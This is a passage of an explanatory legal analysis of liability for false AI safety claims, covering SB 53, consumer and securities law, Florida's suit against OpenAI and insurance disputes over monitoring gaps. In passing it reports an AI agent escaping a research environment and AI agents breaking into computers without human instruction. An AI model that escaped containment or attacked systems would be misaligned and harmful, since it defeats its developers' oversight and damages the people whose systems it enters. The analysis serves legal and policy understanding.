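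To test whether a departure from the stated safeguards is connected to the harm, the examiner replays the session or reconstructs events. This is harder when the departure also removed the evidence. Anthropic's missing filters had left no log, so the company had to search the raw transcripts. Without those transcripts, a finding of no misuse would have been very little evidence that none had occurred.

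The tests can also give conflicting results. Larch's overnight gap coincided with the break-in, but it was short and the monitor would have missed the attack anyway. The customer's exemption was unrelated to the hospital, but it had lasted since the spring without anyone at Larch noticing, so it is stronger evidence that Larch did not keep track of whether its monitor was on.

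## When an untrue safety statement breaks the law

Even if an examiner proves that a safeguard was off, a court can find that the developer broke no law by saying it was on, because each law sets its own conditions for misrepresentation. Some laws require only that the statement would mislead a reasonable customer. Others require proof that the company knew the truth and that someone believed the statement and lost money as a result.

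### Five questions about one sentence

Larch wrote that its monitor watches every customer session with internet access, but the examiner found that it had missed 1,100 in one month, including 500 from a customer whom an engineer had exempted in the spring. A lawyer who wanted to turn that finding into a claim would ask up to five questions:

- **Falsity:** Was the sentence untrue or misleading when Larch made it? If Larch published the system card in the summer, the exemption had already made it untrue. If Larch published it in January, the sentence was true at first, and the claim would depend on Larch having left it online after the spring.
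- **Materiality:** Would the truth have mattered to a reasonable reader? Many customers might not care about 0.9% of sessions, but one customer had no monitoring at all.
- **State of mind:** What did the people behind the sentence know? The engineer knew about the exemption. If the author of the card never asked, that may be careless, but it usually isn't fraud.
- **Reliance:** Did anyone act on the sentence, for example by signing a contract?
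- **Loss:** Did that person lose money because the sentence was untrue?

The hospital could not prove reliance, because it wasn't Larch's customer and had probably never seen the system card. It would have to sue for something other than fraud, such as negligence. Regulators usually don't have to prove reliance or loss, which partly explains why they have brought many of the leading cases.

### Who can sue, and for what

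General consumer-protection law has no exemption for AI, as the privacy group EPIC points out in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The table compares this law with the other main routes.

| Route | Who can act | Falsity and materiality | State of mind | Reliance and loss | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | Federal Trade Commission | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | No proof needed | Neither | Order to change conduct; fines mainly for breaking an earlier order or a rule |
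| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General, some local prosecutors, private parties who lost money or property | Likely to deceive the public | No proof needed | Neither for the state; private plaintiffs need a loss and, for deception, reliance | Injunction and restitution; up to $2,500 per violation for the state |
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | Materially false or misleading, about catastrophic risk or the company's framework | No proof needed, but reasonable good faith is an excuse | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation |
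| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Attorney General | Largely as in SB 53 | Largely as in SB 53 | Neither | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of a duty, or misleading information in reply to a request | Intent or negligence | Neither | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Securities fraud | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors | Material misstatement connected with a sale of securities | Intent or recklessness; negligence for some SEC claims | Neither for the SEC; both for investors | Penalties and surrendered profits; damages for investors |
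| False Claims Act | Justice Department, or an insider on the government's behalf | False claim for federal money, or a false statement supporting one, material to payment | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | Loss only for damages | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim |
| Express warranty | Buyer | Untrue fact or broken promise that formed part of the bargain | No proof needed | Both, though many courts presume reliance | Damages |
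| Common-law fraud | Whoever the statement deceived | False statement of a material fact | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent that others rely on it | Both | Damages, sometimes punitive, or cancellation of the contract |

Where it applies, express warranty law may give a customer the easiest claim, because an honest mistake is no defence. The rule comes from the law on sales of goods, though, and access to a model over the internet may count as a service. If it does, the customer would sue for breach of contract, and a developer's standard terms often exclude promises made outside the contract and cap what the developer has to pay.

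Private parties can also use California's Unfair Competition Law to get a court order rather than money. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under this law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the companies' own warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, so deception is not its main theme. Each nonprofit will have to show that it lost money or property.

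### What SB 53 forbids a developer to say

California's SB 53 prohibits developers of models above the act's computing threshold from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such a statement about their "implementation of, or compliance with" their safety frameworks.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits the first ban. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The ban would not cover a false claim about protecting teenagers from a chatbot's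 bad advice. It might cover Larch's claim about its monitor, because the monitor is meant to stop cyberattacks, but the state would have to tie the claim to harm on that scale.

The act excuses a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", and a developer must meet both conditions. Suppose Larch's head of security sincerely believed that the monitor covered everyone. If she had checked the list of exemptions and someone had left the customer off it, her belief was probably reasonable. If she had never asked whether exemptions existed, Larch's statement would have been made in good faith but would not have been reasonable, so the exception would not apply.

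The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a very large model is subject to the first ban but faces no penalty under the act for breaking it. For the smallest large developer, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, one maximum penalty would be about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum is at least 3%, and for a company with €20 billion in turnover it would be €600 million.

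Under the EU's AI Act, however, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for a misleading answer to a formal request, but not for a misleading blog post alone. The post could still help the Commission show that the company had neglected an underlying duty, such as assessing systemic risk.

SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, and the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that break another law. A private plaintiff might therefore seek an injunction over a breach of SB 53, even though only the Attorney General can collect its penalties. Whether a court would allow this is unsettled. When California sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, it used the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law, and did not name SB 53 in the caption of its complaint.

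### How many violations one false sentence makes

SB 53 caps the penalty per violation but contains no rule for counting violations. The unit used for counting can affect the total penalty far more than the cap does. Suppose Larch is a large developer, its sentence about the monitor appeared in three documents, the documents were online for 90 days, and 2,000 business customers received one of them.

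| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under the Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false claim | 1 | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Each document containing it | 3 | $3 million | $7,500 |
| Each day online | 90 | $90 million | $225,000 |
| Each session the monitor missed | 1,100 | $1.1 billion | $2.75 million |
| Each customer who received it | 2,000 | $2 billion | $5 million |

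The first two rows fit SB 53's wording best, because the act penalises a developer that "makes a statement". It separately penalises a developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so if Larch had also promised the monitor in its framework, the state could add at least one more violation. Counting missed sessions makes more sense for that second violation than for the false statement. A court that chose a small unit could still keep the total down by setting a low amount for each violation, since the penalty has to reflect severity. The constitutional ban on excessive fines also caps the total.

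Courts applying consumer law have been willing to count violations in the hundreds of thousands. In 2020 a California judge found that Johnson & Johnson had deceptively marketed pelvic mesh implants. He penalized the company $1,250 for each of about 275,000 deceptive communications, for a total of $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court reduced the total to $302 million by removing the violations based on sales conversations, because the state had not proved what the salespeople said. An investigator who wants a count to survive an appeal should therefore keep a copy of each version of a statement and a record of who received it.

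New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. The state compared Meta's assurances with internal documents and with what investigators saw when they posed as children online. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, and it imposed $375 million in penalties. The act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. One juror told the Associated Press that the jury had compromised on an estimate of how many teenagers were affected. Meta said it would appeal.

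An AI developer's liability could grow in the same way if a jury counted users. But the state said Meta had deceived its users, while most ChatGPT or Claude users have never opened a system card. A state could more easily count the people who saw a claim in an advertisement or on a sign-up page.

### SolarWinds and its security statement

The closest precedent for a system card is the "Security Statement" that the software company SolarWinds published on its website in late 2017. In it, SolarWinds told customers that it followed a recognised security standard, monitored its network, developed software securely, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what they needed. Russian state hackers later hid malicious code in an update to the company's Orion software, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the update. SolarWinds disclosed the attack in December 2020.

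The SEC sued the company and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that Brown knew from internal assessments that the statement was untrue. According to the SEC, the company had routinely given employees administrator rights they didn't need, and one server's password was "solarwinds123".

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claim over the Security Statement proceed. He found the allegations about access and passwords detailed enough to support the claim. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too, and security mattered to the value of a company that sold software to security-conscious buyers.

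The claims Engelmayer dismissed are just as useful to an AI developer's lawyer. He found general remarks about the company's commitment to security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts too vague to mislead an investor. He rejected the claim over the company's first filings about the attack because the SEC was judging them with hindsight. He also dismissed the claim over the formal risk warnings, since SolarWinds had told investors that hackers might succeed.

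No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. In 2025 SolarWinds asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that its records showed the access controls had existed and that the SEC had mistaken individual lapses for an absence of controls. In November 2025 the SEC permanently dropped the case without receiving a payment, and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Investors had separately settled with SolarWinds for $26 million.

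The 2024 ruling still stands, but it is one trial judge's view of what a plaintiff has to allege and doesn't bind other judges. The SEC's withdrawal makes a similar federal case against an AI developer less likely for now, but investors can still bring one. A developer could also make the argument the company made in 2025. Larch, for example, could say that 1,100 missed sessions in 120,000 were lapses in a monitor that worked. Its statement would have been legally safer without the word "every".

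### False security scores in government contracts

The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act to pursue contractors over their cybersecurity promises. A contractor that knowingly misstates its security to get paid by the federal government can owe three times the government's loss. Insiders can bring the case and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor, reported a security score of 104 to the Defense Department in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. The 11-month delay was probably the most damaging fact, because it made it hard to call the score an honest mistake.

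Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 later that year. The Justice Department alleged that the corporation had submitted a security score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment, and that a laboratory doing defence research had run for years without antivirus software. Illumina, which makes gene sequencers, paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had misrepresented the security of machines it sold to federal agencies. The department argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine.

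All three cases began with insiders and ended in settlements, so they show what companies would pay to avoid a trial, not how a court would have ruled. They apply most directly to a developer that sells to federal agencies and reports test results to them. If Larch had told an agency that its model refused 98% of hacking requests, and a careful re-run then produced 94%, the safe course would be to correct the number immediately, before sending another invoice. If the agency knew about the lower figure and kept paying, Larch would have a partial defence, because courts since *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) have treated such payments as strong evidence that a falsehood wasn't material.

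### Accuracy claims by AI companies

Regulators have also settled cases with companies that exaggerated how well their AI products worked. Evolv Technologies sells AI-based security scanners to schools and stadiums. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. At one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When staff raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false. Evolv paid no fine, but it had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

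Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' records for hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General said the figure was probably inaccurate and had deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to warn customers about the software's limits.

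A rate that low is very hard to establish. By the formula used for Larch's clean sessions, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe error before it could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. An investigator can ask how many summaries the company had checked when it published the number. Similarly, if a developer claims its filter stops 99.99% of attacks, an investigator can ask how many attacks it had tested when it made the claim.

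Both settlements were mild, and neither company admitted liability. The settlements concerned the quality of a product that customers bought, whereas safety frameworks mostly concern dangers to other people. A regulator could argue that customers care about those dangers too, but there is less precedent for that argument.

### Defences

Sorting a developer's sentences by firmness also gives a first indication of which ones it could defend in court.

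A company takes the least legal risk when its safety statements are vague, because courts assume that no reasonable person relies on vague praise, often called puffery. "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" would probably be protected, like the general remarks in SolarWinds' press releases. The protection weakens when a company adds something that a reader could check. "Our models are safe because every release passes independent testing" contains a factual claim about testing, and the praise in front of it doesn't protect that claim.

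In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the court said such an opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about what it knew or how it had checked, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

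*Omnicare* concerned documents for selling securities, but its reasoning suits risk assessments well. Anthropic rated one risk "very low" in February 2026, when it did not know that its biology filters were missing from its contractor platforms. Under *Omnicare*, a sincere rating would be protected as an opinion if Anthropic had checked as thoroughly as a reader would expect. A reader might well expect a company to know where its filters were running. That protection would not cover Anthropic's description of the filters themselves, because whether they ran on a given platform is a fact.

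A company's promise is generally not a misrepresentation just because the company later breaks it. A plaintiff suing for fraud must show that the company didn't intend to keep the promise when it made it. If OpenAI promised round-the-clock monitoring of security logs and later cut the night shift, that would not be fraud. If it had never budgeted for a night shift, a jury might infer that it had never meant to have one. Having intended to keep the promise is no defence to a breach-of-contract claim, and almost none under SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its published framework whatever it intended.

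Federal securities law gives forward-looking statements extra protection in investors' lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. The exclusion may soon matter because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites an amended version of the filing from 10 November.

**Ambiguous wording** helps a company more against some opponents than others. Under the FTC's policy, if reasonable consumers could read a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. A False Claims Act case depends on how the company itself understood the words. The Supreme Court held in *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023) that a contractor that believed its claims were false when it made them can't escape liability because its lawyers later thought of a reasonable interpretation.

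In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, if emails from before the release show that staff already thought the misalignment safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, OpenAI has a respectable argument that any statement about its compliance was reasonable and made in good faith. If the emails show that staff planned a safeguards report and ran out of time, the ambiguity in OpenAI's framework would help it very little. Either way, SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false statements, not failure to comply with the framework.

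A developer may also argue that **no customer relied on the statement**. This would defeat many claims by private plaintiffs, since few customers could honestly testify that they chose a model because of a detail in its system card. Investors in a listed company can overcome the argument more easily, because courts can presume that a public falsehood affected the share price. The argument generally fails in actions by the FTC, the SEC or a state seeking penalties. These enforcers must still show that the statement was material, however, and if readers ignored it, that is some evidence that it wasn't.

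| Statement | Best defence | Where the defence is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously" | Vague praise | Beside a specific claim that is false |
| "We believe the risk is low" | Honest opinion | When the company had not checked, or had contrary findings |
| "We will test every new model" | Promise about the future | Contract claims; SB 53, if the promise is in the framework |
| "Safeguards apply to large-scale deployment" | Ambiguity | When staff understood the words differently at the time |
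| "Our monitor covers every session" | No customer relied on it | Regulators, who needn't prove reliance |

### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. The state relies on advertisements and public remarks much more than on OpenAI's safety framework.

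The deception count includes the allegation that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". To prove it, the state will need a particular statement about testing and evidence of what OpenAI did. "Adequate" is a matter of judgement, so OpenAI could present the statement as an honest opinion. The state alleges that Altman personally pushed out GPT-4o without sufficient safety review and that OpenAI ignored its own scientists' warnings. If internal messages support these allegations, they would weaken that defence by showing that OpenAI knew facts that contradicted its stated opinion.

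The fraud count is narrower and names only OpenAI. It rests mainly on the statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and on OpenAI's description of safety as core to its mission. The first is easier to test because "by default" suggests that protective settings were on, while the second is close to vague praise. The state alleges, as a fraud claim requires, that consumers relied on these statements and that minors were harmed as a result. But it also alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes carelessness, which would not normally be enough for fraud.

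An untrue safety statement can bring civil penalties under Florida's consumer-protection law of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The Florida Attorney General alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 such children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

The parties have so far fought mostly about which court should hear the case. It moved to federal court in the summer and went to Judge Aileen Cannon, and Florida asked for it to be returned to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A federal judge sent it back in September (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). The judge found that state consumer claims don't belong in federal court merely because they are based on a violation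 of federal law. Florida's complaint cites the federal children's privacy act in this way.

On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and misrepresenting its safety, reliability and accuracy. The motion cites the Hugging Face breach and later incidents. News outlets had reported no ruling on it by early December.

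The incidents may help the state show danger, but they have little to do with most of the statements in the June complaint. An agent's escape from a research environment doesn't prove that ChatGPT's settings for teenagers were off. Florida would do better to compare the incidents with what OpenAI had said about containing and monitoring its tests.

### Whether liability leads companies to promise less

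Developers have an incentive to make vague promises, such as "appropriate" monitoring, because it is much harder to penalise them for breaking one. A developer that promises to monitor every session can face a penalty for missing a single session. SB 53 strengthens this incentive because it requires developers to comply with their own frameworks but leaves them a great deal of freedom over what those frameworks say.

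Research on what companies tell investors gives some support to the worry that the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose less. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies sued in 827 class actions over their disclosures provided less information afterward. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) found that companies disclosed more after their states made one kind of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. But Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) found that companies in the western United States issued fewer earnings forecasts after a 1999 ruling made securities fraud harder to allege there, perhaps because they had less need to protect themselves against accusations of hiding bad news.

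These studies are about financial information, which investors demand constantly and can soon compare with results. A safety framework has fewer readers, and its promises may go untested for years. That probably makes it easier for a developer to retreat without anyone objecting.

AI developers' conduct so far is consistent with either view. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to satisfy SB 53, and Gallagher considers that framework much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. A cautious lawyer would recommend this approach. On the other hand, OpenAI's newer governance framework promised a risk tier for loss of control, which the Midas Project says OpenAI's older framework doesn't cover. OpenAI had also dropped its firm promise of outside access in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, so liability under the act can't explain that change. Competition between developers might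 explain it, or a belief that the earlier promises were unworkable.

SB 53 also limits how far a large developer can scale back its framework, which must address ten subjects, including how the developer uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must publicly justify any material change to the framework. It can cover the subjects in vague language, but omitting one would violate the act.

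Companies may become more cautious in what they say about both risks and safeguards. In their lawsuit, the nonprofits use developers' honest warnings against them, and Florida does the same in its motion. According to Stan, the state argues that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". In response, a developer might stop publishing its worst-case estimates. But staying silent is also legally risky, because consumer law covers misleading omissions, and Florida has sued OpenAI for failing to warn as well as for what it said.

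Some weakening of promises would be harmless. If Larch changed "every session" to "every session except those we exempt for testing", it would be promising less but giving its customers more information. The damage comes when a developer replaces a testable promise with an untestable one, and penalties for false statements do nothing to prevent that. Fixed legal duties would, because a rule such as keeping monitor logs for a year would apply to every large developer, including one that had promised nothing.

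## How insurers test safeguards when a claim arrives

An insurer that receives a claim compares how the company described its safeguards when it applied for cover with what investigators found after the loss. If the two differ, the insurer may still pay, refuse the claim, or seek rescission, which cancels the policy as if it had never existed. The insurer can usually decide sooner than a court, so it may be the first outsider to judge whether a safeguard was working.

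### From notice to decision

The policyholder reports the loss, often within days. The insurer usually replies with a reservation of rights, a letter saying that it will investigate and perhaps start paying but may still deny the claim. The insurer then collects the application and its attachments, the full policy wording and the forensic findings, relying on the policyholder's duty to cooperate.

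The insurer has to check whether the safeguard was in place on several different dates. An answer on an application normally has to be true when the company gives it, while a promise to maintain a safeguard may apply for the whole policy year. An exclusion usually depends on the facts at the time of the loss. The exemption that Larch's engineer made in the spring, for example, would not make a January answer false, but it might break a promise to keep that answer true.

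The insurer may lose the right to rescind if it learns that an answer was false and then renews the policy or keeps collecting premiums without objecting.

### The missing sailors of the Juno

English courts once enforced promises in insurance policies strictly. The leading case, *De Hahn v Hartley* (1786), concerned the Juno, a ship that left Liverpool for Africa and the West Indies. The policy contained a written promise that the ship had sailed with at least 50 men, but it had sailed with 46 and taken on six more in Anglesey about six hours later. It still had 52 when an enemy captured it months later. The shortage had nothing to do with the capture, but the insurer, who had already paid, won his money back.

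The promise was an insurance warranty, and the court required exact compliance. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania repeated in 1810 that "the contract does not exist unless it is literally complied with". A statement made during negotiations but left out of the policy only had to be substantially true. Under the old rule, if Larch had warranted that its monitor was always on, it would have lost its cover permanently at nine on Saturday evening, even for an unrelated loss a month later.

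The UK softened the rule with section 10 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, which removes cover only for losses that occur, or result from something that happens, between the breach and its remedy. A policyholder can remedy even a missed deadline. The law firm CMS gives the example of installing a burglar alarm after the date in the policy, which brings the risk of theft back to what the insurer had agreed to. Under this section, the Juno would probably have regained its cover in Anglesey.

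Larch would be in a worse position, because the hospital break-in happened while its monitor was off. Larch could turn to section 11 of the *Insurance Act 2015*, which covers terms that tend to reduce a particular kind of loss, or loss at a particular place or time. The insurer can't rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the actual loss in the circumstances in which it occurred.

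The failed replay seems to show that, since the monitor would have missed the attack. But according to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the insurer can keep its defence if the breach "could potentially have had some bearing" on the risk. In *Mok Petro Energy v Argo* (2024), the High Court also suggested, in remarks not necessary to its decision, that the question is the effect of complying with the whole term, not the effect of the particular breach. The insurer could answer that monitors generally reduce the risk of such break-ins, so Larch might lose even with a convincing replay.

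American law varies by state. These rules show the range:

- **California:** An insurer can rescind over a material false statement even if the applicant made it innocently.
- **Illinois:** The false statement must be in the policy or the written application. The insurer must show that the applicant intended to deceive it or that the statement materially affected the risk.
- **New York:** A false statement is material only if the insurer would have refused to make that contract had it known the truth. For most policies, a broken warranty defeats a claim only if the breach materially increased the risk of a loss that the policy covers.
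- **Nebraska:** A breach of a warranty or condition must exist at the time of the loss and contribute to it.

In Nebraska, the failed replay could therefore win the case for Larch.

### Four legal tools

An insurer can use four different tools against a policyholder whose safeguards fell short, and it often tries several at once.

| Tool | What the insurer has to prove | Result if it succeeds | Link to the loss |
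|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatement in the application | The answer was false and material; intent to deceive matters in some places | Rescission and usually a refund of the premium; in the UK, sometimes only a smaller payment | Usually none |
| Insurance warranty | The policyholder promised a fact or precaution, and the promise was untrue or broken | In the UK, no cover until the breach is remedied; in US states, the result varies | None under the 1786 rule; now often some effect on the risk |
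| Condition of cover | Payment depended on a step that the policyholder didn't take | Refusal of the claim, while the policy continues | Depends on the wording and the law |
| Exclusion for failing to maintain safeguards | The loss falls within the words of the exclusion | Refusal of that loss only | Set by the exclusion, from "root cause" to "in any way involving" |

A condition helps the insurer refuse a claim only if it is a condition precedent, which the policyholder must meet before the insurer owes anything. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an insurer can only claim damages under English law for breach of an ordinary condition, and such a breach rarely causes the insurer much loss. Labelling a condition as a condition precedent in the policy is important but doesn't settle whether it is one.

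### Disputes over cyber insurance

Insurers have already used these tools in disputes over ordinary computer security. None of the three best-known produced a court ruling on whether the safeguards were good enough.

**Travelers v. International Control Services (2022).** International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer, bought a $1 million cyber policy that began on 4 April 2022. Its president had signed the application and a separate statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. In May, ICS suffered a ransomware attack, apparently its second in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, Travelers discovered that ICS had used multi-factor authentication for its firewall but not for its server.

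Travelers sued in July, saying it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). Seven weeks later ICS agreed to rescission. The agreement left nobody with cover under the policy for any past, present or future claim, and each side paid its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS therefore also lost cover for losses unrelated to the ransomware attack. It may have agreed because it thought it was unlikely to win, or because a $1 million policy was not worth the legal fees.

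**Columbia Casualty v. Cottage Health (2015).** Cottage Health, a group of Californian hospitals, left about 32,500 patients' records open to anyone on the internet for nearly two months in 2013. Its insurer, Columbia, paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit, more than $860,000 to respond to the breach and more than $168,000 in defence costs, while reserving the right to dispute coverage. It then sued to recover the total, about $5.15 million.

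Columbia used all four tools on the same policy. Cottage had answered "Yes" to a series of questions on a form called a "Risk Control Self Assessment". Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) compares several of those answers with what its investigators reported:

| Cottage's answer | Columbia's allegation |
|---|---|
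| It replaced factory default settings | A default setting had allowed anonymous access since someone first installed the server's operating system |
| It checked for security patches weekly and installed them within 30 days | Some software was so old that patches no longer existed |
| It reassessed security threats at least yearly | It reviewed its security policies once every three years |
| It audited outside companies that held sensitive data every year | It produced no evidence of auditing the supplier involved in the breach |

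The policy also excluded any loss "in any way involving" a failure to "continuously implement" the controls in the application. Read literally, this exclusion could defeat almost any claim, because few companies keep every control running continuously. But it had an exception for employees who negligently bypassed a control. Columbia argued that the exception did not apply because Cottage had never had the controls. A developer with a similar policy would want to show that its monitor existed and that an engineer had negligently bypassed it.

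A federal court dismissed Columbia's first lawsuit in July 2015 because the policy required mediation or arbitration first. Business Insurance (2015) called this a victory for policyholders but noted that the court had not addressed whether the exclusion was acceptable. Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016. The federal court paused that case because of a related one in state court, and Columbia appealed the pause (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). The case is therefore better evidence of what insurers write into policies than of what courts will enforce.

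In February 2024, ransomware attackers hit the Canadian city of Hamilton and demanded about C$18.5 million. The city did not pay, but by June 2025 it had spent C$18.3 million on response, recovery and outside experts. Its insurer refused a C$5 million claim because the city had not finished introducing multi-factor authentication, according to CHCH's *Councillors seek answers after Hamilton denied insurance claim for 2024 cyberattack*. Staff had begun the rollout in January 2024 and had reached only some departments before the attack.

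Global News (2025) reported that the policy did not cover losses where the absence of multi-factor authentication was the "root cause" of the breach. To refuse the claim, the insurer therefore needed evidence that the rollout was incomplete and a forensic finding that the attackers had got in because of it. Hamilton's own legal review supported the refusal, and the city did not sue. The review is some evidence that the refusal was justified, because the city had good reason to want the opposite answer.

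### When a monitor covers 80% of the work

Suppose a company called Alder sells AI agents that pay invoices. On its insurance application, Alder answers yes to a question about whether it monitors all agent activity, but its monitor covers only 800 of the 1,000 jobs that customers have given the agents. In one of the other 200, an agent accepts a forged invoice and sends $2 million of a customer's money to a criminal. The customer sues, and Alder claims on its policy.

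- **Misstatement:** Alder's answer was false when it signed. Its insurer uses its underwriting rules to show that it would have charged $120,000 instead of $90,000 had it known about the gap. In California it could probably rescind, refund the $90,000 and pay nothing. In the UK, if Alder had made an honest mistake and the insurer would have changed only the price, the insurer would pay 90,000/120,000, or 75%, of the claim. Alder would receive $1.5 million.
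- **Warranty:** If the policy contains a promise that Alder will monitor all agent activity, Alder has broken it. A UK insurer could refuse the claim, because the gap was still open and Alder could hardly show that missing monitoring had no bearing on the risk. In Nebraska the insurer would need evidence that a monitor would probably have stopped the payment.
- **Condition:** If full monitoring is a condition precedent, the insurer can refuse this claim, subject to the same UK and state rules. Alder keeps the policy for other losses. If it is an ordinary condition, the insurer probably has to pay.
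- **Exclusion:** Under Cottage's broad wording, the insurer would probably win unless the exception for negligent employees applied. Under Hamilton's "root cause" wording, the result would depend on a replay. If the monitor flags the payment in time, the insurer has a good case. If it accepts the forged invoice as the agent did, the missing monitor was probably not the root cause.

Monitoring 80% of its workloads does not entitle Alder to 80% of its claim under any of the four tools. That proportion is also a poor measure of the risk, since the 200 unmonitored workloads may have handled the most money.

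If the same loss had happened in one of the 800 monitored workloads, Alder would have a strong defence to the exclusion and a reasonable one to the warranty and the condition. But the insurer could still rely on the misstatement, which usually needs no link to the loss. Alder's best defence might be that the question was ambiguous. If "monitor" could mean keeping logs for later review, and Alder logged everything, a court might find Alder's answer true, because courts generally interpret ambiguous insurance forms against the insurer that wrote them. The examiner should obtain the form, any definitions attached to it, and Alder's emails with its broker.

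### Cover for AI in 2026

Insurers are increasingly excluding AI from ordinary business policies. In the United States, the organisation that drafts much of the industry's standard wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. An exclusion like this might matter little to a shop, but it could remove most of an AI developer's cover, however good the developer's safeguards were.

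Broad exclusions may also cause disputes, because many losses now involve AI somewhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes the head of the insurance broker Marsh warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh has an interest here, since brokers earn money by arranging cover, but the concern is reasonable. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft a defamatory advertisement and then rewrites it, the policyholder and insurer could easily disagree about whether the loss arose from AI.

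Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a report that found most insurers' policy wording doesn't mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute. After the Hugging Face incident, Rosanes (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, argued that standard cyber policies leave liability unclear when AI agents attack without human instruction. A victim like Hugging Face may have a fairly ordinary claim for unauthorised access to its computers. The developer's claim is harder because, for example, its insurer might invoke an exclusion for deliberate acts. A court would then have to decide whether an agent's plan to break into a computer counts as the company's intention.

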